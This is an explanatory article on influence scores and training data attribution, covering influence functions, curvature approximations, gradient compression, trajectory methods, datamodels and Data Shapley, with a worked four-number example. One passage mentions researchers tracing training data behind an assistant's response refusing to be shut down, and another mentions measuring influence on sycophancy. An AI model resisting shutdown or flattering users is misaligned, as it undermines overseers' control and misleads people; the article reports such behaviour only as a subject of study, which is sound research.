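# Influence scores for cleaning, deleting and selecting training data

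## What does an influence score measure?

An influence score is a number that estimates how much one training example changed a machine-learning model. Influence scores are part of training data attribution, the study of how individual training examples, or groups of them, affected a trained model. Practitioners use the scores to clean datasets by looking for mislabelled or harmful examples, to delete the effect of particular examples from a trained model, and to select which examples to train on. The idea comes from 1970s statistics and has been widely used on neural networks since 2017.

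A model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, or the start of a sentence into probabilities for the next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. A loss function measures how bad the model's output is on each training example. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average loss. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameters against the gradient to lower the loss. Retraining means repeating this process from the start, usually on altered data.

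Developers train language models in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they pretrain a model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes later and takes less computing, they train the model further on example prompts and responses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers won't repeat the process just to measure what one web page contributed.

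### Taking one example out

Doing it over again is nevertheless the definition. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in some measurement of the model when one removes the example and trains again. If the measurement is the loss $L$ on an example $r$, the effect of the training example $z$ is

$$L(r,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(r,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on everything and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training on everything except $z$. A positive result means that the loss on $r$ went up when $z$ left, so $z$ had been helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, use the same sign convention.

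For example, a model with a single parameter, $\theta$, is trained on the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 11 and always predicts $\theta$. Its loss on a value $z$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the data, so the trained model predicts 5. Retraining without the 11 gives a prediction of 3, so the leave-one-out effect of the 11 on the prediction is −2.

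Computing this figure for each of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs, which is easy with four numbers but takes a lot of compute with neural networks. Neural network training also usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of one example. The only way around this is to average over many runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) say in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that even a fairly coarse estimate would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

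*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment with a small network and a dataset on concrete, in which the retrained models' outputs looked almost the same whichever example the researchers left out. With a very large number of retrained models, the average outputs did differ, and an attribution method detected the differences. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that people often care less about such averages than about what their particular model would have been without the example. That question has an exact answer once one fixes the random starting point and the order of the data.

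### From removal to a small change in weight

Statisticians were looking for ways to avoid retraining long before large neural networks existed. Jaeckel published the infinitesimal jackknife, a close relative of the influence function, in 1972. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", which is how fast an estimate moves as an observation at a given value gains a little weight. Cook's work on spotting influential observations in regressions followed in 1977. Hampel worked in robust statistics, the search for estimates that a few bad observations cannot greatly distort. The mean is not robust, because if somebody types 1,100 for 11 in the four-number data, it jumps from 5 to 277.25, while the median stays at 3.5.

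Much of this early work used tiny datasets, in one case with 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) extended the method to modern machine learning, including neural networks.

The trick is to treat removal as the end point of a gradual change. Every example has a training weight, the factor by which its loss counts in the average; with $n$ examples each weight is $1/n$. One changes the weight of $z$ by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, works out how quickly the best parameters begin to move, and extends that straight line all the way to removal. The derivation in Koh and Liang's appendix needs these symbols:

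- $R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ is the average training loss, which $\hat\theta$ minimises.
- $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the trained parameters.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. It describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters.
- $\Delta$ is the move away from $\hat\theta$ that the weight change causes.

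At the lowest point of a smooth loss the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. After the weight change the training loss is $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and its gradient has to be zero at the new parameters:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0.$$

Since $\Delta$ is small, one can replace each gradient by its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change times $\Delta$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanishes, which leaves

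$$\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0.$$

The second term in the square bracket, once multiplied by $\Delta$, is a product of two small quantities, so the derivation drops it. Solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The influence function is the rate $\Delta/\epsilon$, that is, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Removing $z$ takes away its entire weight, so $\epsilon=-1/n$ and

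$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta \;\approx\; \tfrac1n\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side can be computed without retraining the model. For the four numbers, the loss on the 11 has gradient $5-11=-6$, the Hessian is 1 and $n$ is 4. The estimated shift is −1.5, so the influence function predicts that the model would give 3.5 without the 11, while the true value is 3.

The argument requires that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, and their Hessians are too large to invert directly, so practitioners approximate the formula.

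### Why 3.5 and not 3

Even with an exactly quadratic loss and exact arithmetic, the estimate is off by a quarter of the true shift, because removing one number in four is not a small change. After a weight change $\epsilon$ on the 11, the exact prediction is $(5+11\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. The influence function replaces this curve with its tangent line at $\epsilon=0$, which is $5+6\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=-1/4$, which removes the 11, the line gives 3.5 and the curve gives 3.

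All of the error comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Restoring it reduces the curvature from 1 to $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$ and changes the shift to $-1.5/\tfrac34=-2$, which is correct. The 1/4 is the leverage of the 11, which measures how much an observation affects the model's prediction for that same observation. Here, raising any of the four values by 1 raises the mean by 1/4. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) generalizes this correction by accounting for the curvature lost when each example is removed. In linear and logistic regression, this means dividing the original estimate by one minus the leverage, which adds very little computation.

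The repair matters more when the model is large relative to the data. In ordinary linear regression, the average leverage equals the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The repair therefore makes little difference for a small model with plenty of data, but when there are about as many parameters as examples, the plain influence function tends to badly underestimate the effect of removals. The error may not affect rankings at all. Each of the four numbers has the same leverage, so every true shift is 4/3 of its estimate and the order doesn't change.

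### Influence on what?

A shift in billions of parameters means little to anybody, so the usual score estimates the effect on a loss. The chain rule gives the score of a training example $z$ for an example $r$:

$$s(z,r) = \nabla L(r,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Dividing it by $n$ gives the estimated leave-one-out effect. A positive score again means that $z$ helps with $r$. Sign conventions differ between papers, so readers have to check the sign each time. Koh and Liang measure how the loss changes when $z$ gains weight, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, therefore interpret a positive value as harm.

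The reference set contains the examples on which we measure the effect, such as a validation set not used in training. The score for the whole set is the sum or average of the scores for its members. We can also measure the effect with functions other than the loss. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the formula for any target function, whose gradient replaces $\nabla L(r,\hat\theta)$.

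Suppose the reference set for the four-number model is a single new case with the value 3. The model predicts 5, so its loss and gradient there are both 2. The training value 11 gets a score of $2\times(-6)=-12$, which means it does harm. Dividing by 4 gives an estimated change in loss of −3 from removing it. That would take the loss from 2 to −1, which is impossible because half a squared error cannot be negative. The true loss after removal is 0, since the retrained model predicts exactly 3.

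The leverage correction makes the estimate worse here, because a shift of −2 along a slope of 2 gives a change of −4 and an estimated loss of −2. The score uses a second straight line to approximate the loss on the reference value, and that line falls below zero where the real curve reaches its minimum. Putting the corrected prediction of 3 into the loss function itself gives the right answer. A score can therefore give the right direction of an effect and still be useless for forecasting the resulting loss.

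In a model with one parameter and a Hessian of 1, the Hessian has no visible effect on the score. Koh and Liang showed its effect in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training 7 was scored as helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 as harmful. When they included it, many of the 7s were scored as harmful, because learning from them made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. The Hessian accounts for how much the loss on the other training examples rises when the parameters move. If those examples vary little along some direction, moving the parameters that way raises their loss only slightly, so one example can move the model a long way.

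Koh and Liang also give a case where using a misjudged test example as the reference revealed the cause of a model's errors. They trained the model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the original data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. When training patients were scored against one of those misjudged children, the 4 children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative scores.

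### Self-influence

Often no reference set is available. One can then score each training example against itself, and this score, $s(z,z)$, is its self-influence. For the four-number model, it equals the squared gradient, which is 9 for the 2, 4 for the 3, 1 for the 4 and 36 for the 11.

| Training value | Prediction after removing it and retraining | Influence-function estimate | Self-influence | Score for a reference value of 3 | Score for a reference value of 10 |
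|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5.75 | 9 | 6 | −15 |
| 3 | 5.67 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | −10 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 1 | 2 | −5 |
| 11 | 3 | 3.5 | 36 | −12 | 30 |

A high self-influence means that the model's loss on an example depends heavily on whether it trained on that example, because the rest of the data gives the example little support. The 11 stands out equally whether a typist hit the 1 key twice or somebody really measured an 11, and we can't tell which happened from the four numbers alone.

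Real datasets pose the same difficulty on a large scale. Feldman and Zhang define an example's self-influence as its leave-one-out effect, which is the probability that a model classifies the example correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. To estimate this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and compared the models that had seen an image with those that had not. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. By eye, these looked like a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual images. Removing the whole group lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random group of the same size, whereas the loss should have been small if errors had dominated the group.

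Their explanation is that some rare examples are the only ones of their kind in the training set. They looked for pairs in which a training image with high self-influence also clearly affected the model's prediction on a test image of the same class. They found 1,462 test images with at least one such partner, of which 1,298 had exactly one.

A reference set can distinguish a typing error from a rare value if it contains the right cases. The 11 scores −12 against a reference value of 3 but +30 against a reference value of 10, where the 2, 3 and 4 become the harmful values. If the reference set has no large values, a genuine 11 scores as badly as a mistyped one. An example is "helpful" only with respect to the reference set, so if that set consists of toxic text, the training examples with the highest positive scores are those that most promoted the toxicity.

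### Cleaning, deleting and selecting

Someone cleaning a dataset needs only the order of the scores to decide which examples to check. It hardly matters that the influence function gives 3.5 instead of 3, as long as the 11 ranks first. A person can then check it against the original record. Koh and Liang proposed self-influence for this purpose, to choose which labels a human should inspect.

Deletion is stricter because the size of the estimate matters. When a patient withdraws consent, for example, a hospital should remove the effect of that patient's record from its model. The examples to delete form the forget set, and all the others form the retain set. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Moving the four-number model from 5 to 3.5 leaves a quarter of the 11's effect in place.

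Forget sets also tend to contain many examples, and the effect of removing them together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. With a second 11 in the data, the mean is 6.2. Removing either 11 lowers it by 1.2, but removing both lowers it by 3.2. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples usually has a larger effect than the sum of its members' effects.

Selection concerns a model that has not been trained yet. Someone who wants a coreset, a small subset that works nearly as well for training as the full data, needs examples that are sufficient together. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, most influence methods instead identify examples that are necessary given all the rest. These can be opposites. If one could keep only one of the four numbers, the best choice would be the 4, which is closest to the full model's prediction of 5 and has the lowest self-influence,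 and the worst would be the 11. Redundancy is also a problem. In the data with two 11s, choosing the two numbers with the highest self-influence gives the same number twice.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one does not justify conclusions about the others. They add that the value of data changes as the model learns. Text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that contributed almost nothing early on may become useful once the model has learned what that text builds on.

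## How are the scores computed for a large neural network?

The formula for the influence score contains $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the Hessian. A network with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*). For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian alone would take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes per entry.

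Even with unlimited storage, the inverse of the Hessian might not exist. Grosse, Bae and colleagues give two reasons in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Large networks usually have many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, so the loss is completely flat in some directions. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and at that point the loss can curve downwards. Practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian, leave it out, or estimate the data's effect another way.

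### Damping

The usual first fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.001, and the training gradient and the reference gradient are both 1 for each parameter. Without damping, the first parameter contributes 1 to the score and the second contributes 1,000. With $\lambda=0.1$, they contribute 0.91 and 9.9. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore change the scores a lot.

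Damping on its own doesn't reliably fix downward curvature, so Grosse and colleagues also replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. This is the Hessian one would get if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters, and for the usual losses it never curves downwards. The score becomes

$$s(z,r)=\nabla L(r,\theta)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the final parameters, whether or not training has reached a minimum, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

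The repair changes what the score estimates. Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that the damped version estimates the effect of slightly adjusting the existing model rather than retraining from the start. The weight of $z$ changes slightly and the parameters adjust, with one penalty for moving far from the trained parameters and another for changing the model's outputs on the training data. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

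One also doesn't need the whole inverse matrix. It is enough to compute the single vector $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(r,\theta)$ and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Koh and Liang did this with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. To find $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$ for a vector $v$, it starts from $x_0=v$ and repeats

$$x_j = v + \left(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I)\right)x_{j-1}$$

with a small constant $\alpha$, until $\alpha x_j$ settles at the answer. Each repetition costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and an accurate result often takes thousands of them.

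### EK-FAC

EK-FAC is much faster because it gives $G$ a structure that makes it easy to invert. The name is short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, which has 16 million weights, it works like this:

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each layer has its own block of $G$. The block for this layer still has 256 trillion entries.
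2. Use the fact that the gradient for the layer's weights is a product of two short vectors: the layer's inputs $a$, and the gradient $d$ of the loss with respect to its outputs. If $a$ and $d$ are statistically independent, the block is the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$, where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$ and $S$ is the average of $dd^\top$. The Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. $A$ and $S$ have only 32 million entries between them.
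3. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which together give 16 million directions in which to measure the curvature separately. The older method, K-FAC, gets the curvature in each direction by multiplying an eigenvalue of $A$ by an eigenvalue of $S$. EK-FAC keeps the directions but estimates each of the 16 million curvatures from data.
4. To apply the inverse to a gradient, rotate the gradient into these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotate back.

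In symbols, the last step is

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v\approx Q(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top v,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the curvatures. The gradients that go into $S$ come from outputs sampled from the model's own predictions, because using the actual training text would give a different and usually worse approximation.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each position in the text separately, and ignored the attention layers, which combine information from different positions. The estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's.

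The remaining difficulty was the gradients of the training examples, which are too large to store and so must be computed again for each new reference example. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work in two ways. They either searched only training sequences that shared distinctive words with the reference example, or held dozens of reference examples in memory in compressed form and scored each training gradient against all of them before discarding it. The word filter can miss the most interesting cases. When the reference example was an assistant refusing to be shut down, the top sequences for the largest model shared few words with it but had similar themes. One was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

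### Compressing the gradients

Storing the training gradients would avoid the repeated work, but for a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradients of just 10,000 examples take up about 140 terabytes, according to *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026). A common solution is random projection. One multiplies each gradient by a matrix $P$ of random numbers with $k$ rows and $p$ columns, which leaves $k$ numbers in place of $p$. If $k$ is large enough, the dot product of two compressed gradients stays close to the original. The score is then

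$$s(z,r)\approx\left(P\nabla L(r,\theta)\right)^\top\left(PHP^\top\right)^{-1}\left(P\nabla L(z,\theta)\right),$$

and the matrix to invert has only $k$ rows and columns. One computes the compressed gradient of each training example once and keeps it for all later reference examples.

However, $P$ itself can be too big. Choe and colleagues calculate that compressing each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would need a 128-terabyte projection matrix. Their method, LoGra, uses the same product of $a$ and $d$ as EK-FAC. It compresses the two short vectors separately and multiplies the results, so it never has to form the full gradient, and its projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte.

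Choe and colleagues argue that LoGra can reasonably discard nearly all of a gradient because damping already does something similar. If gradients tend to be small where the curvature is small, damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c+\lambda)$, which is close to zero for the flattest directions. LoGra can therefore keep only the directions that K-FAC finds most curved. The argument is weaker for a random projection, which doesn't favour the curved directions.

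Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several corrections in a method called TrackStar. They turn each gradient into

$$u(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt V},$$

divide $u(z)$ by its own length, and take the dot product with the corresponding vector for the reference example. $V$ estimates the average squared gradient of each parameter. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, already keeps this estimate during training, and dividing by $\sqrt V$ stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating.

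The matrix $R$ replaces the Hessian and is computed by averaging products of the compressed gradients. Chang and colleagues mix a version computed from training examples with one computed from the reference examples. The reference examples were factual prompts built from templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", and without the mixture many of the top-scoring training texts merely resembled the template. The mixture reduces the weight of about 1,000 of the 65,536 stored directions, the ones the prompts share most. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model without filtering them first.

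Later methods shrink the stored gradients further. *LoRIF* (2026) stores each gradient as a product of small matrices, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses only one bit per number.

How the gradients are compressed can affect the ranking more than whether the Hessian is approximated with K-FAC or EK-FAC. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of both methods on 500,000 candidate sentences, using 16 pairs of test sentences for each of four grammatical phenomena. K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked the candidates almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. But compressing the reference gradients as Grosse and colleagues did gave rankings that correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from random projection. The test was small, but it suggests that two people who both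 use EK-FAC may get rather different rankings if they compress the gradients differently.

### Gradient similarity

A cheaper option is to leave out the Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, did this with TracIn, which adds up how much the loss on a reference example fell each time training used $z$. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each training step uses only a small random batch of examples. If the batch at step $t$ contains only $z$, the parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, where the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying this move by the slope of the reference loss gives

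$$L(r,\theta_t)-L(r,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(r,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

A positive value means the step helped with $r$. The TracIn score of $z$ is the sum of the values for all the steps that used $z$.

Suppose the four-number model starts with a prediction of 0 and takes its first step on the 11, with a learning rate of 0.1. The prediction rises to 1.1, closer to a reference value of 3. TracIn estimates that the loss on the 3 falls by 3.3, while the actual drop is about 2.7. Once the prediction reaches 5, another step on the 11 moves it away from 3 and raises the loss. A score computed only from the final model cannot show that the 11 was useful early in training and harmful later.

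Nobody can afford to evaluate gradients at every step of a large training run, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,r)=\sum_{t\in\text{checkpoints}}\eta_t\,\nabla L(r,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The checkpoint estimate assumes that training used each example once between one checkpoint and the next (*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, 2024). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the exact version assumes plain SGD with one example per batch, which would be far too slow in practice.

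Many practitioners use only the final model. Gradient similarity then amounts to setting the Hessian to the identity matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues say it takes by far the least computation of the gradient methods they tested, because it does not require estimating curvature.

A plain dot product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. Suppose the reference gradient is $(1,0)$ and two training examples have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(10,100)$. The first points the same way as the reference gradient and scores 1, while the second is almost at a right angle to it but scores 10 because it is so long. Unusual examples often have long gradients, and Chang and colleagues found that such outliers ranked near the top for many different reference examples. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the first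 example and about 0.1 for the second.

The same division works with a Hessian. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies it to EK-FAC scores, so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. The highest-scoring examples are then the ones that change the reference loss most for a given overall change in loss.

But normalising discards the gradients' lengths, which are also informative. In the four-number model with a reference value of 3, the cosine is 1 for the 2, the 3 and the 4, and −1 for the 11, so the scores no longer show that the 11 matters most. Self-influence becomes useless, because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself. Normalised scores are good for finding related examples but can't be used to predict how much removing those examples would change the loss.

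### Following the training run

TracIn also does not account for how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. Suppose training goes through the four numbers one at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, and the prediction is 5 when training reaches the 11. Skipping the 11 would leave the prediction 0.6 lower. Each later step shrinks this gap by a tenth, so after 20 more steps it is 0.07. TracIn gives the 11 full credit for its step however much training follows.

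SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, accounts for the later steps. It estimates how much the final loss on $r$ would have risen if training had left $z$ out of the update at step $t$:

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(r,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{u=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_uH_u)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

$T$ is the number of steps and $H_u$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $u$. In the example above, each factor in the square bracket is $1-0.1=0.9$. The formula contains no inverse and applies even if training hasn't reached a minimum, but it requires a record of the run, including the batches, the learning rates and the parameters along the way. If training uses $z$ several times, each use has its own score.

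The formula assumes SGD training, but developers train almost all modern language models with an optimiser called AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and updates the parameters using the first average divided by the square root of the second. Leaving out $z$ also changes both averages, which affect later updates. Because the squares enter the update through a division, one can't represent the removal as a simple shift in the parameters.

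*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a corrected version, AdamW-influence. This version applies the small change to the gradient instead of the parameters and follows it through the parameters and both averages. Computation still grows in proportion to the number of steps. The correction improved the rank correlation with actual removals by 10% to more than 300% in the paper's four settings. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step as linear, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run.

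Ilyas and Engstrom compute the derivative exactly. Their method, MAGIC, gives every training example a weight $w_i$, which is normally 1, and regards the final measurement as a function $f(w)$ of these weights. The derivative of $f$ with respect to the weights is the metagradient. To compute it, MAGIC replays the training run backwards:

1. Compute how the measurement changes with the final parameters.
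2. Load the parameters, the optimiser's averages and the batch from the last step, and work out how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the measurement through this step.
3. Work out how the measurement changes with the state of the model before the step, go back one step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up the contributions of each example over all the steps.

Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the replay keeps only a few and recomputes the others as needed. In practice this takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. The sum of any group's metagradient entries, with the sign reversed, predicts the effect of removing that group of examples. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data from an image classifier, these predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the losses after retraining.

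MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but this still gives a straight-line estimate. If the four-number model were trained until it converged, MAGIC would therefore give the same 3.5 as the influence function.

MAGIC also needs the training run to be repeatable, with a fixed random start and data order, and smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth enough. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

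Each replay handles one measurement, such as the average loss on a whole validation set, so separate scores for 500 test images take 500 replays. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by starting each replay from a weighted mixture of the gradients of many test images. Because derivatives add up, the result is the same mixture of the images' metagradients. The method measures a limited number of these mixtures and approximates each image's metagradient by the closest combination of them. Finding that combination takes one extra forward pass through training per replay.

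The best mixtures depend on the purpose. Chen and colleagues designed MAGE to reproduce the whole table of scores with as little total error as possible, so it concentrates on the test images with the largest scores. SPELL gives each image equal importance, which is better for predicting the effects of removing training data. For an image classifier and 500 test images, SPELL's predictions with 100 replays had an average correlation of 0.45 with the true changes after removing 1% of the training data. Using the 100 replays on 100 individual images gave 0.34, and using 500 replays, one per image, gave 0.91.

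### Learning the effect from many retrained models

With enough computing power, one can estimate influence without gradients by training many models on random subsets of the data. *Datamodels* (2022) records each model's output on a chosen test example, then fits a linear regression that predicts this output from which training examples were in the subset. Each training example's coefficient is its influence score. For image classifiers trained on random halves of the data, the regression's predictions for new subsets almost perfectly matched the average output of 100 models trained on each of those subsets.

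Datamodels estimate the effect of an example within subsets of a particular size, averaged over what else is in them. For instance, if the four-number model is trained on every possible pair of the numbers, its average prediction is 7 for the pairs that include the 11 and 3 for those that don't, a difference of 4. Removing the 11 from the full data lowers the prediction by only 2, because the 11 makes up a quarter of the full data but half of a pair. Datamodels need no assumptions about smoothness or curvature, but they assume that the effects of the examples add up.

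*TRAK* (2023) aims at the same predictions with far fewer models. It approximates a trained network by a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients, and for such a model a formula can replace the retraining. The central part of the score is

$$\phi(r)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z),$$

where $\phi$ is a randomly projected gradient and the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of all the training examples. TRAK averages over several separately trained models to reduce the effect of chance, so it has to store a compressed gradient for every example and every model. It works only for differentiable models, and only as well as the linear approximation.

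The original recipe doesn't divide by the gradient length, which can matter a great deal at scale. Chang and colleagues used TRAK to find the sentences that state a given fact. For each fact, they divided 1 by the rank of the first correct sentence, then averaged the results, so a perfect score is 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing from about 300 candidates per fact, and 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attributed the drop to the missing normalisation and to TRAK computing the gradients of a function other than the loss.

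### Data Shapley

Leave-one-out effects can miss the influence of duplicated information. Suppose two documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, and a model answers a question correctly only if it was trained on at least one of them. Removing either document alone doesn't change the answer, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though removing both would make the model answer incorrectly.

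Data Shapley avoids this by averaging an example's contribution over subsets of all sizes. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a shared profit among players, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the training examples as the players. If $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$, the value of example $i$ in a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples is

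$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the subsets of each size, so every size has the same total weight. The value therefore equals the average rise in performance when $i$ is added, if the examples are added in a random order. In the example with the two documents, whichever is added first produces the entire rise, so each has a value of one half.

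*Data Shapley* (2019) derives the formula from three conditions. An example that never changes performance must get a value of zero, two examples that always contribute equally must get the same value, and if the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each example's value must be the sum of its values under those two. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, up to a constant factor. This is a good argument for using it if the aim is to pay people fairly for their data. Someone who wants to know the effect of deleting one record from a large dataset has less reason to care about that record's contribution to a subset of ten examples.

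Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model for every possible subset of the data, which is over a million models for just 20 examples, so in practice people sample the subsets. An example's value also depends on the rest of the data. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) presents this as a fundamental limitation and studies a version that averages the value over datasets drawn from the same source.

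### Scoring by internal representations

The methods that need the least computation compare examples without using any training gradients. A neural network turns a text into lists of numbers, called representations or activations, and similar texts tend to get similar lists. A training example's score can be the dot product of its representation with that of the reference example. This score measures similarity, which can differ from influence, and a general-purpose representation contains no information about how the model learns.

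AirRep, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, learns this from experiments. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples each and measured the loss of every resulting model on held-out examples. They then trained a small text encoder so that its scores ranked the subsets in the order of their measured effects. For a subset $S$ and a reference example $r$, the score is

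$$f(r,S)=e(r)^\top\sum_{z\in S}\alpha_z\,e(z),$$

where $e$ is the encoder's output, a list of 384 numbers. The weights $\alpha_z$ add up to 1 and are larger for examples whose dot product with $r$ is large in either direction. A few relevant examples can then outweigh hundreds of irrelevant ones, which a plain sum doesn't allow. Once the encoder exists, AirRep is nearly two orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods, but it assumes that what it learned from one model and dataset carries over to others.

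*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) starts from a direction $v$ in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as sycophancy. The full version of the method replaces the gradient of the reference loss in the influence formula with the gradient of the activation along $v$. This measures influence on the trait in general instead of on one sentence.

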